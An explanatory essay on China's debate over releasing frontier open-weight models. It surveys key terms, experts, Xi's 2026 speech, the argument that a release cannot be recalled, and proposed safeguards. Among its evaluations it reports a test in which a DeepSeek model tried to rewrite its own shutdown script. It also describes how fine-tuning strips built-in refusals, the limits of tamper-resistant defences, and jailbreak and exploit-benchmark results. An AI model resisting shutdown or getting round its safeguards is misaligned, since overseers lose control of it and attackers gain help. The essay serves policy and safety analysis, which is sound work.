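# The Chinese debate on releasing frontier AI model weights: scientists, legal scholars and industry

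## Open weights, and who takes part in the Chinese debate

The Chinese debate on open-weight AI concerns whether, and on what conditions, companies in China should publish the trained parameters of their most capable models. Several companies already do, and anyone in China or abroad can download these models. Some are at or near the frontier, meaning the highest capability reached anywhere at the time. Safety researchers in China worry about what people will do with the downloaded models, while many legal scholars worry more that the threat of lawsuits will deter developers from sharing them. The companies mostly defend the practice, though some do not release their best models. China's leader has called for both openness and control in the same speech.

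### What a downloader gets

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model answers well. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), defines weights as the parameters that determine a model's output for a given input. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers sells access through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to the model and receive text back. The company can monitor and filter that traffic, change the model quickly or close an account. A company that releases open weights puts them online for anyone to download, run and alter.

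The downloader can then run the model on private machines with no connection to the developer, so a bank or a ministry can use it to process documents without sending them outside the organization. The downloader can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new examples. A law firm might teach it contract language this way. The same procedure can teach a model to stop refusing dangerous requests. The report *Beyond the Binary* (2026) bases much of its case for caution on this, arguing that others can bypass the built-in safeguards and that nobody can contain the model once it is released. The download also doesn't include any filters that the developer ran separately on its own servers.

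In July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI opened its model Kimi K3 to users as a hosted service and promised to release the weights later that month. Until then, outside developers could not inspect, modify or run the model themselves, as Axios noted in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

Anyone can download open weights, but running the largest models takes expensive hardware. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, estimates that running the most capable ones at full capacity costs millions of dollars. Most individuals cannot afford that, but a company, a government or a well-funded criminal group could. Small models from the same families can run on a phone.

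Open weights also fall short of full open source. Many people in the field reserve that term for projects that also share their training data and training code, which few developers do. Meinhardt and colleagues profiled four prominent Chinese model families at the end of 2025 (Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5) and listed the weights, architecture and code as open for all four, but not the training data. An outsider can therefore change such a model but cannot rebuild it from scratch or check what it learned from. The licences are permissive. DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.5 use the MIT License, which is among the most permissive, while Moonshot asks for a credit line from products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Licence terms are legal conditions, and nothing in the model file enforces them.

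### Kaiyuan and anquan

Two Chinese words are often misread abroad. The first is *kaiyuan* (开源), "open source", which most Chinese speakers use for open-weight releases and for many other things. According to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, speakers and press summaries at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai in July 2026 applied it to models, research experience, developer tools and data sets, and in March the state news agency Xinhua had used a related official slogan for a chip architecture. That slogan, *kaiyuan kaifang* (开源开放, "open source and openness"), goes back to a 2017 national AI plan. Webster observes that the plan's drafters could not have been thinking of today's language models. *Kaifang* is broader still, since Chinese officials also use "openness" to mean trade and investment.

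So an official who praises *kaiyuan* has not promised that companies may publish the weights of their next and strongest model. The Strategist claims that Chinese makes no distinction between open source and open weights, which seems too strong. Two legal scholars, Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei, make that distinction in the title of a June 2026 article on the move from open-source code to open weights (权重开放), which *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) cites at length. Specialists can be precise about the difference, while slogans are vaguer and leave more room to change course.

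*Anquan* (安全) is harder to translate because it means both safety, as in a machine that does not hurt people by accident, and security, as in protection against attackers or threats to the state. In the bilingual text of President Xi Jinping's WAIC speech, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), official translators translate the word differently in different places. The English has "security" where Xi asks how to guarantee *anquan* once algorithms take part in decisions. It has "safety and security" where he says that China gives equal weight to development and *anquan*, and it omits "equal weight".

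The choice matters for open models because a call for *anquan* review could mean testing whether a model helps people build a pathogen, checking it for forbidden political content, or keeping Chinese technology out of foreign hands. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, notes in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (2026) that China's first technical document on "emergency response" for generative AI dealt mainly with content risks, though foreign safety researchers might hope the phrase covers other risks. He adds that the meaning of "controllable" (*kekong*, 可控) has also shifted. In the 2010s it referred loosely to state control over the technology. Since the early 2020s it has also referred to human control over AI systems, and lately to industrial control.

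### Scientists, lawyers, companies and the state

The safety scientists and evaluators cluster in a few institutions in Beijing and Shanghai, of which Tsinghua University is the most central. Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry (CAICT) are among the members of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that the association mostly represents China abroad and does not test models itself. Several of its members do test models, both for answers that would embarrass the state and for the ability to advise on making dangerous chemicals, though Singer and colleagues could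 not always tell how good the tests were.

These scientists have influence because professors like them often take policy ideas to senior leaders in China. Andrew Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua dean, advises the State Council, China's cabinet.

Ng (2024), in *AI Policy in China*, describes Concordia AI as a Beijing-based social enterprise for AI safety and governance. It runs a public platform that monitors the risks of frontier models. Its English newsletter, *AI Safety in China* (2026), is one of the main sources on this debate for foreign readers, though Concordia AI is itself a participant. Concordia AI's founder, Brian Tse, told Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site, that many experts at WAIC in 2026 feared that threats and misuse were developing faster than society's defences.

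Two drafting groups stand out among the legal scholars. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research academy, led the group that wrote the Model Law on Artificial Intelligence. A second group, centred on the China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL), wrote a rival text called the Scholars' Draft. Zhang Linghan, who directs CUPL's Institute of AI Law, is prominent in the debate on open-source rules. A third group, at Nanjing University, joined them in April 2026. Other lawyers, including Zhu Yue of Tongji University in Shanghai and Chen Bing of Nankai University in Tianjin, argue in journals and at official meetings. Chen presented his views on open-source controls in May 2026 at a roundtable convened by the Intellectual Property Court of the Supreme People's Court, so at least some of this work reaches people who decide cases.

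It is less clear how far the debate reaches the people who write rules. *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, from the newsletter Geopolitechs, judged that academics debate AI governance intensely but that much of this debate has had little effect on policy. Professors can still bring ideas to top officials, since a minister may listen to a professor who has no role in drafting the rules.

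The companies differ more than the phrase "Chinese open source" suggests:

- DeepSeek, a start-up that grew out of a hedge fund, became famous with its open-weight model R1 in January 2025.
- Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi, and Z.ai, which was called Zhipu and came out of Tsinghua, are also start-ups and also release their main models.
- Alibaba sells cloud computing as well as building the Qwen models. It kept its strongest Qwen model behind an API for part of 2026, then went back to releasing weights with Qwen 3.8.
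- ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, publishes some models and keeps its flagship Doubao models closed.

People within a single firm can disagree about open release. Moonshot technicians told The Strategist's author in May 2026 that their research team favoured it, while the marketing team wanted a closed model because it would bring in more revenue. Companies' influence with the government is easier to explain than the scholars' because companies build the models. Premier Li Qiang invited DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a high-level symposium after the company had attracted wide attention.

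All of them address a state that has several bodies they can approach. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet and has led on rules for generative AI. It does much of its current work through TC260, a standards committee whose documents are not binding by themselves but show where regulators are heading. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, read the committee's 2025 framework as a sign of growing concern about abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI. Concordia AI has since won a seat in the committee's working group on AI safety (Concordia AI, *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, 2026), which gives it a formal way to contribute to standards.

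The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) plans the economy and wants AI adopted throughout it. The Ministry of Commerce became involved in 2026, when it called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on their most advanced models, some months before the October export proposal. Even specialists are unsure which of these bodies is responsible for AI safety. The candidates mentioned in the Sinica podcast episode *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026, Xi's AI Speech* (2026) were the CAC, the NDRC "or somebody new".

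### Xi's speech of July 2026

The official position that everyone now cites comes from Xi's address to WAIC on 17 July 2026, his first appearance there in person and his longest public statement on AI. In the first of four observations in the English version, *Full text* (Xi, 2026), he called on countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". In the second, he said that AI must be "secure and controllable", and asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent malicious use and keep AI under human control. Near the end, he said that with AI advancing so fast, governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

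Some foreign commentators took the first of these lines to mean that China had decided to keep releasing open models whatever the risk, but most specialists did not. Sheehan points out that the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 contained a single, very similar line, and he takes the new one as a restatement of the status quo. He had expected a stronger endorsement, because much of the speech was a pitch to developing countries, and free models are China's best offer to them. Webster calls the pairing an unresolved tension. He sees it as a version of a formula Xi used in 2014, that development and security each require the other, and thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance them.

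Others doubt that Beijing sees a conflict at all. On the ChinaTalk podcast episode *Kimi and Xi*, Aqib Zakaria compared the Chinese view of AI to a common view of the internet, that one can spread it as widely as possible and also have good cybersecurity. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, expects doing both to get harder because each open release near the frontier puts more capability beyond Beijing's control.

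The specialists whom Stanford's DigiChina project gathered for its *Forum* on the conference paid more attention to the second half of the pairing. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China thought Xi was not ready to abandon open source, but expected more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may release. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies noted that this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI, but declined to conclude that China's leaders share the international safety community's worry about systems whose goals diverge from their makers'. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group saw a subtle shift, and linked it to Chinese models now being close enough to the frontier that China faces the problem itself.

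The sceptical readings are more convincing. The speech's line on open source is old and commits nobody to anything, while its words on loss of control are newer. The English summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), keeps the sentence on open source but leaves out the closing one on loss of control. The summary is condensed and omits other things too, so this probably reveals little about intentions, but anyone who read only the summary got a more one-sided version of the speech.

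### No national AI law

China has no comprehensive AI law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported on 4 November that the country still lacked a unified national statute on AI, under a headline saying that work on one would speed up. The State Council had already said in 2023 that it would work toward an AI law, according to DigiChina's *Forum* (2023) on an early expert proposal. In March 2026 the head of the national legislature's standing committee promised more research on AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026). Two articles in state media the next month argued that conditions were not ripe for a unified law, but in May the State Council put faster work on comprehensive legislation on its agenda.

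Chinese regulators issue separate rules on topics such as AI companions and the labelling of AI-generated content, and base them on existing data and cybersecurity laws. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* (2026) calls this a "small-incision" approach. The revised Cybersecurity Law of October 2025 has a general article on AI, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* summarises as promising state support for research and better risk monitoring and oversight.

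The scholars' texts are therefore proposals, and a clause in one of them that shields open-source developers has no legal force yet. English-language accounts sometimes blur this, partly because "Model Law" sounds official, though Cheung and Wang are careful about it. The Model Law came out of a CASS research project, and neither the legislature nor the State Council asked for it. Its full title has always included the words "expert draft for suggestions" (专家建议稿), and the Nanjing scholars gave their draft nearly the same label.

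## The argument that a weight release cannot be undone

A Chinese company that wants to publish a model's weights faces few legal hurdles, because China's rules on generative AI apply mainly to companies that offer services to the public. The safety case for caution starts from what people in the debate call irreversibility. If a hosted model turns out to be dangerous, the developer can change it or switch it off, but it can't do this to copies of a published model that are already on other people's machines.

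The subject came up at several prominent meetings in 2026, including a forum on frontier AI and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) that Concordia AI held during WAIC on 19 July. More than 20 experts and policymakers attended, according to Sina Tech's *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布* (2026). The sessions covered monitoring frontier risks, preparing for agents that escape control, and managing risk across countries. Concordia AI's August account of the forum listed open weights first among the topics. The speakers it named included Xue Lan, Shanghai AI Laboratory director Zhou Bowen, and the Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio.

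Gu Lingyun (辜凌云) of Peking University had already raised the difficulty of recalling weights in May, at the roundtable convened by the Supreme People's Court's Intellectual Property Court. Cheung and Wang paraphrase Gu as saying that nobody can recall published weights, and that once people have modified the files and passed them on, neither the developer nor the regulator can see where they went. At the same meeting, Gu described open weights as a kind of national infrastructure, and was not arguing against openness.

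### How the argument runs

Liu Dayiheng (刘大一恒), who leads the work on Alibaba's Qwen language models, gave a more detailed version that covered most of the argument. He was speaking on 3 November on a panel about open AI at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, in eastern China. When the moderator asked about safety, he first said that open models "do have some extra safety problems" compared with closed ones (translated from Jia, 2026, *在乌镇，对话开源AI的未来*).

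His first point was that a release is irrevocable (不可撤回) because a model spreads widely as soon as it is out. Alibaba has released more than 470 Qwen models, which have been downloaded more than four billion times. That figure overstates the number of users, since automated systems often fetch the same file repeatedly. But one complete copy on a machine the developer doesn't control is enough to make a release irreversible. A recall would also have to reach the altered versions, which have many different owners. Cheung and Wang report more than 100,000 Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face, the main website where developers share models.

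For the same reason, the developer cannot repair the copies. Liu said that a developer can fix a faulty closed model online in real time, but not an open one. The company behind a hosted model replaces the version on its own servers, and users get the new one the next time they ask a question. A company that has published weights can only release a corrected version and ask people to switch. Most businesses probably will, but somebody who was exploiting the fault has good reason to keep the old file.

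In September 2025 the Chinese standards committee TC260 issued guidelines on responding to AI incidents, which sort them into four levels of severity. According to Concordia AI's summary, providers should monitor a model's inputs and outputs in real time, contain an incident by measures such as suspending the service or retraining the model, and report to the regulator. These measures are sensible for a company that runs the model, but publishing the weights limits their reach. The company can still retrain its own copy and take down its own download page, but it cannot monitor or suspend copies running on other people's computers.

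Liu also argued that an open model lacks an outer protective barrier, because the developer's filters stay on its own servers. That barrier can matter a good deal. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a Concordia AI test in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of cases without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them. But Gao Xinbo, president of Xidian University in Xi'an, told a WAIC session on 17 July that adding guardrails to a model no longer works once the model can reason, plan and use tools, because it can then understand their blind spots. *中外学者共议AI能力边界与安全底线* (Long and Wang, 2026) reports this as a warning about AI generally. If he is right, someone who downloads a model loses somewhat less protection than Liu implied, because the hosted version was not so well protected to begin with.

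Without the filters, the only remaining protection is what the developer trained into the model. Developers add most of this protection in post-training, after the model has learned language, when they teach it to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. These refusals are encoded in the weights, so further training can change them. Liu said that third parties who hold the weights can find ways around the built-in guardrails. Bengio made the same point about Chinese open models in April, telling Fortune (2026) that users can simply strip the safeguards away and that such models could ultimately be more dangerous than Mythos, Anthropic's powerful closed model.

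Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, found about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that had been deliberately fine-tuned to remove their safeguards, according to the summary of his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025). The count covers models from all countries and does not show how many people use them or what for. Some users want a model that refuses less because they write crime novels or study toxic language. But the count does show that removing safeguards has become routine, even for hobbyists outside the large laboratories.

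Gu's warning supplies the last step in the argument, which is that developers and regulators cannot see how a downloaded model is used. A company that hosts a model has accounts, payment details and records of what people asked, so it can notice that a customer keeps requesting attack code and tell the police. When the same customer runs a downloaded copy, no record reaches the developer or the regulator, and they may not learn of the misuse until it has caused harm. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, also treats this as an open problem. It defended open models at length in *模型开源，力破西方偏见* (2026), but still asked who would be responsible, after a release, for disclosing flaws, reporting serious incidents and governing the altered versions.

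Liu made a point that adds to this problem, although he offered it as an objection to rules that sort models by capability. He thinks people may be underestimating what today's models can do, and said that in a few years better post-training methods might unlock abilities already latent in today's open models. Even careful testing before release shows only what people can get out of a model with the methods available at the time. Those methods improve afterwards, so a release that was reasonable on the evidence could turn out badly even if nobody made a mistake in the tests.

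### Warnings about weights and warnings about AI

Readers outside China often see this argument attributed to eminent Chinese scientists. Several of these scientists have warned strongly about AI, but their 2026 statements are mostly about AI as a whole.

Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, met Bengio and other scientists at the Royal Society in London in April. The signed statement from that meeting warned that, if current trends continued, groups with limited technical skill could use some state-level cyberattack methods within a year, according to the institute's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026). The statement called on countries to work together against the spread of such capabilities. Capabilities can spread through theft, paid access and independent development by a rival as well as through published weights, so someone could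 sign the statement and still favour open release with better defences.

Zeng Yi, a professor at Renmin University who has worked on AI ethics for years, spoke in Beijing on 25 July. *人工智能安全风险凸显 业内专家共议“让AI做成好事”* (Zhao, Liu and Kong, 2026) reports that his team has catalogued 176 patterns of bad human behaviour and found fewer than 30 of them in today's large models. He concluded that many risks have yet to surface and that scattered, single-point defences will not cover them. He was talking about large models of every kind. The finding seems more worrying for downloadable models, because a bad pattern that surfaces after release stays in every copy, but he did not say this himself.

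The same is largely true of Zhou Bowen's speech at the WAIC session on 17 July, a different event from the safety forum two days later. He compared AI's rapid progress in programming with its near standstill in scientific discovery. Xiong Hui of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou) came closer to the subject there. He distinguished between AI that is kept in line by outside rules and punishment, AI that is built so that it cannot do harm, and AI that has no wish to do harm. He said most current work is still at the stage of outside rules. A developer that publishes weights loses the power to apply such rules, though Xiong did not put it that way.

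Many of the people who have spoken directly about weights come from companies and law faculties. Besides Gu and Liu, they include Gao Xi (高熙), a research engineer at DeepSeek who was on the same Wuzhen panel. He first defended his employer's practice, saying that models carry risks whether a company publishes them or sells access, and that the malice may come from people or from the AI itself. But he conceded that openness may enlarge the safety problem. Guangming Online's *从“系好安全带”到“以人为本”，2026年乌镇峰会聚焦AI安全* (2026) reports that his colleagues were dealing with this by analysing the models and limiting some of the abilities of the open ones.

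Concessions from Alibaba and DeepSeek are stronger evidence than the same words from a campaigner would be, because both firms have built their reputations abroad on open releases and gain nothing by exaggerating the drawbacks. The concessions also suggest that hardly anyone in the Chinese debate denies the basic facts; the disagreement is over how much those facts matter.

### The same flaw in two models

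An example helps to show where the difference lies. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose a developer launches a model, and on day 30 somebody posts a trick that gets it to help break into a common brand of office router. Criminals start using the trick at once and break into two offices' routers a day. If the developer hosts the model, it needs three days to fix the problem, by which time six offices have been affected. The developer can use its records to identify the accounts that used the trick, close them and warn the victims.

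Now suppose that the developer published the weights on launch day. It again needs three days to make a corrected version, which it releases on day 33. Law firms and universities install it, but the criminals keep the old one. The break-ins continue until the manufacturer closes the hole in the router, 180 days after the trick appeared. By then there have been 360 break-ins, and the developer has no records to show who was behind them.

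Let *r* be the number of break-ins a day, *F* the days the developer needs to fix the model, and *D* the days the rest of the world needs to make the trick useless. The hosted model leads to *r* × min(*F*, *D*) break-ins and the downloadable one to *r* × *D*. Irreversibility therefore costs *r* × (*D* − *F*) break-ins when *D* is the longer of the two, and nothing at all when the outside world is quicker than the developer. Changing the assumptions one at a time gives these results:

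| Case (invented numbers) | Break-ins a day | Days the trick works | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Downloadable model | 2 | 180 | 360 |
| Downloadable, router repaired in 10 days | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Downloadable, one criminal in ten able to run it | 0.2 | 180 | 36 |
| Hosted for 45 days, corrected, then published | 2 | 3 | 6 |

The result depends mostly on *D*. A flaw in widely used software may take days or months to repair, so the gap between the two kinds of release is tolerable or even small. If the model helps somebody make a pathogen, the repair is a vaccine or a treatment, and *D* could be years. How much irreversibility matters therefore depends on which harms a model makes possible.

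The fourth row reflects an objection that a senior engineer at Zhipu raised with Cheung and Wang in July. The engineer said that publishing the weights of the largest Chinese models changes little, because most people lack the computing power to run them on a scale that would threaten China's security, and the one actor that has it, the United States, already owns stronger models. In the example, this lack of computing power cuts the break-ins by nine-tenths but still leaves six times as many as with the hosted model. The objection is fair for the largest models today, but hardware tends to get cheaper and a published file does not expire, so the share of people able to run it will probably rise.

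The example also overstates the advantage of hosting a model, because it assumes that criminals who lose access give up. They might well turn to another capable open model.

### Hosting first, publishing later

The simplest reply, shown in the last row of the table, is staged release. The developer first offers the model as a hosted service, where problems can still be corrected as they appear, and publishes the weights only after fixing them.

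Chinese companies already do something like this. Moonshot uploaded the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, eleven days after it opened the hosted service. In the example above, a trial that short would have ended almost three weeks before anyone found the flaw. Moonshot may have chosen this order for purely commercial reasons rather than for safety. Concordia AI's briefing of 10 September also listed a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3. DeepSeek's written policy, published on 3 December, goes further by requiring one approval for a model's hosted service and a separate one for the release of its weights.

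A longer wait would catch more problems, but it would hardly catch some kinds at all. Users of a hosted model use it with the filters on, and they cannot retrain it unless the company sells that service. Their reports are mostly about this protected version, but after release the unprotected model will circulate for years, along with whatever versions others make from it. To learn about those, the developer has to remove the filters and try hostile fine-tuning itself before release. Even then, it can test only the methods it knows, which was Liu's point about latent abilities.

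Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* complains that DeepSeek and Alibaba followed another developer's open release within weeks, with models of similar capability but no comparable safety evaluations. The article grants that the two companies may also have judged their models safe, but outsiders could only take their word for it. Others have little reason to rely on a waiting period if the company can end it whenever it likes, based on evidence nobody else sees.

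### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Another approach is to prevent the model from learning dangerous material. Sören Mindermann, who leads technical research on AI science and policy at the University of Cambridge, proposed this at the WAIC session on 17 July. He sees the question as how to release models openly, rather than whether to do so. He said developers should filter the most dangerous pandemic-related knowledge out of the training data, because it is hard to make a model "forget" it afterwards.

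A model that refuses to explain how to make a virus more contagious may still contain the explanation, and someone who trains the refusal away can then get it. If the model never learned the explanation, removing the refusal yields a confident but uninformed answer. Casper's figures partly support this reasoning, since he credits the curation of training data with improving a model's resistance to tampering about tenfold.

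Filtering training data has limits that no amount of care removes. Someone can still teach the model the missing subject from other texts, though this takes more effort and expertise than removing a refusal. A capable model can also work with a document the user supplies, even if it saw nothing similar in training. Filtering also suits some dangers better than others. The most alarming facts about pathogens fill a small, specialised part of the scientific literature, and few customers would miss them. Skill at attacking computer systems overlaps heavily with ordinary programming, one of the main uses of these models, so filtering out everything useful to a hacker would probably produce a model that programs poorly.

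Gao Xi's remark about limiting the abilities of open models may refer to something of this kind, though he did not say which abilities would be limited or how. If DeepSeek publishes models that are deliberately weaker in a few areas than its hosted ones, it would set a useful precedent. Outsiders would need test results for both versions to tell whether the limit was real and whether it survived fine-tuning.

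### Safeguards that resist retraining

Chinese universities have also tried to build models that stay safe when somebody retrains them for harmful uses. Concordia AI summarised two papers on this from mid-2025.

The first, *SDD: Self-Degraded Defense against Malicious Fine-tuning*, comes from the South China University of Technology. Safety training normally teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. SDD instead teaches it to answer a different, harmless question, so someone who asks how to build a bomb might get instructions for making coffee. This is meant to make attacks self-defeating, because fine-tuning the model towards harmful answers also damages its general ability to follow instructions, including harmful ones. SDD did better than other defences on several benchmarks (standard sets of test questions).

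The idea is ingenious because it makes the model useless if fine-tuning removes its refusals, instead of relying on the refusals to survive. But honest customers fine-tune too, so the model has to break when trained on an attacker's examples and keep working when trained on a customer's. The attacker can also discard the ruined model, go back to the original download and try something else, as often as patience and money allow.

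The second paper, from Peking University and Tsinghua, concerns unlearning, which means removing knowledge that a model already has. Earlier methods train the model away from unwanted answers, which tends to suppress the knowledge without deleting it. The paper's method instead changes the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers the model computes while it processes a text. It applies a projection, an operation that flattens a list of numbers onto fewer dimensions. In the simplest case, if *u* is a direction of length one that carries the unwanted subject, the projection replaces a list *x* with *x* − (*x*·*u*)*u*, which has nothing left along *u*. For example, flattening points on a graph onto the horizontal axis turns both (3, 4) and (3, 9) into (3, 0). The operation is irreversible in the sense that nobody can work out the original point from the result alone.

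The researchers tested the method by making models unlearn natural-science subjects from the ScienceQA benchmark and hazardous knowledge useful for making weapons from the WMDP benchmark. It beat the alternatives on both. According to Concordia AI's summary, the erased information cannot be recovered even through retraining. That may well be right for information that passes through the projection, but it seems too strong for a model whose weights someone else holds, since the holder controls the whole network and can teach it the subject again from new material. Mindermann's remark that it is hard to make models forget suggests similar doubts about unlearning in general.

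Casper estimated that, as of late 2025, such defences could withstand "a few dozen, maybe a couple hundred at best" steps of hostile fine-tuning, where each step is one small adjustment of the weights on a handful of examples. Full training runs take many thousands of steps. Even multiplying his upper figure by the tenfold gain from filtered data, which is a generous way to combine the two, gives about two thousand steps, which a determined person with rented hardware could manage. The defences are still worth having because they stop casual tamperers, who are the most numerous, and make tampering harder for the rest, but they do not protect against the well-funded group that people worry about most.

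The defender has to choose any safeguard before release and cannot revise it in copies already downloaded, while attackers can take as long as they like and use methods developed later. Researchers test a safeguard against the attacks they know of, so a good benchmark result shows only that it resists those attacks.

### Control that remains after release

Yuyuan Tantian is more optimistic, arguing that open models can "self-heal" (自愈). Research institutes, companies and independent developers can all inspect an open model, find its flaws and build protections without waiting for a single supplier to issue an update. The more people use a model, the account argues, the more chances there are to fix it. This is an advantage for a hospital or a bank, especially if the original developer has lost interest or gone out of business. But the repairs reach only users who want them, and the criminals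 in the router example did not want them.

Others would place the controls elsewhere. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control once they publish, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Mindermann's second proposal in Shanghai fits this approach. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, would check who their customers are and limit high-risk capabilities to those they trust. The largest models need so much hardware that many people who download one will have to rent machines to run it, and cloud companies can ask them for identification. This would restore some of the visibility that Gu said developers and regulators lose. It would do little about small models that run on a laptop, or about organisations with their own machines, and it would need cloud companies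 in many countries to apply the same checks.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2025), which Bengio co-wrote, lists 16 open problems in data, training, evaluation, deployment and monitoring. Nobody has yet demonstrated a safeguard that withstands a patient, well-equipped attacker who has the weights. There is also no reliable way to measure in advance how capable other people might make a model, or to track altered copies once they circulate.

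If so little works reliably after release, safety depends mostly on the decision to release, and some Chinese lawyers who favour open source have accepted that. Zhou Hui and Zhang Linghan, the lead drafters of the two rival scholarly proposals for an AI law, published an article in *Science* in 2025 with co-authors including Fu Hongyu of Alibaba and Wu Shaoqing of DeepSeek. They praised China's rules for exempting open-source releases, according to Concordia AI's summary. They also acknowledged possible "extreme risks" from the misuse of open models, proposed "a more cautious approach" to frontier ones, and urged Chinese developers to be "more transparent and evidence-based" in showing that such systems are safe.

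## Misuse, loss of control, and how much a release adds to the risk

In the debate over releasing frontier weights, Chinese experts worry mainly about cyberattacks, chemical or biological weapons, and AI systems that escape human control. The evidence on cyberattacks is much better than the rest, partly because testers can have a model attack a practice network but can't run an equivalent test for a biological attack.

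Each of these risks also has to be compared with the risk that exists without the release. If an attacker could already get the same help from another model or a search engine, publishing the weights changes little. Researchers call the risk that a release adds its "marginal risk", and the Chinese experts who are relaxed about open weights rely heavily on this concept.

### Cyberattacks

Lu Chuanying of Tongji University describes the basic worry in *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (2026), a collection of essays on AI misuse from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. He writes that criminals and terrorists don't need to know how to build a model, because open models and commercial APIs already let them automate attacks and get around defences. His concern therefore extends beyond the release of weights.

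The most detailed Chinese numbers come from CAICT, the research academy under the industry ministry, which published tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai in November 2025. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, non-experts using plain-language requests got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm unmodified. The models refused less than 40% of the time when testers used more advanced wording tricks, and resisted 53.7% of the time when asked to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose. CAICT rated two of the models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable".

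A success rate of about one in three understates the risk, because people can ask again. If the attempts were independent, the probability of getting working attack code at least once in three attempts would be 1 − 0.673³, or about 70%. The true figure is probably lower, because a model that refuses a request once will often refuse it again.

CAICT's numbers don't measure how much these models add to the risk. All 15 were open, so there is no closed model for comparison, and "working attack code" can mean something fairly basic. CAICT also pointed to KawaiiGPT, a black-market tool that spread on the code-sharing site GitHub in September 2025 and takes less than five minutes to install. Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI in his newsletter ChinAI, contrasted this with an outside analysis of such tools, which found that they help low-level hackers but are "technically underwhelming".

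Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences built a harder test called PACEbench. A model must work out which of several machines to attack, combine flaws, and get past real defences. The seven frontier models they tested completed some of the simple tasks but did much worse on networks of several machines. None got past a real defence such as a web application firewall, which filters suspicious traffic to a website. The researchers concluded in 2025 that the models did not yet pose a significant threat in real attacks.

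That conclusion was soon out of date. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and published the results as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model receives a flaw and has to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. The most serious exploits let an attacker run any code on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the 41 tasks, while the best American models achieved it on an average of 20.

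The other test was The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Model | ExploitBench score | Average step reached (of 32) | Complete attacks in 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, the best open model in June 2026 | 24% | 11 | not given |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | 17 | 1 |
| Most capable US closed models | not given | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

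Both sides of the debate can use these results, since Kimi K3 was well behind the American models but clearly ahead of the best earlier open one. Its one complete attack in ten runs is hard to interpret, because that result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to over 40%. The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately left a way through.

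The gap may be smaller for a criminal than the table suggests. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure the most the models could do. Anyone using the public versions faces those safeguards, whereas Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The testers published their first results four days before Moonshot uploaded the weights, so those results don't show what hostile fine-tuning could add. In October, Concordia AI reported that Kimi was curbing offensive cyber use, which would help more with the hosted service and later releases than with copies people already have.

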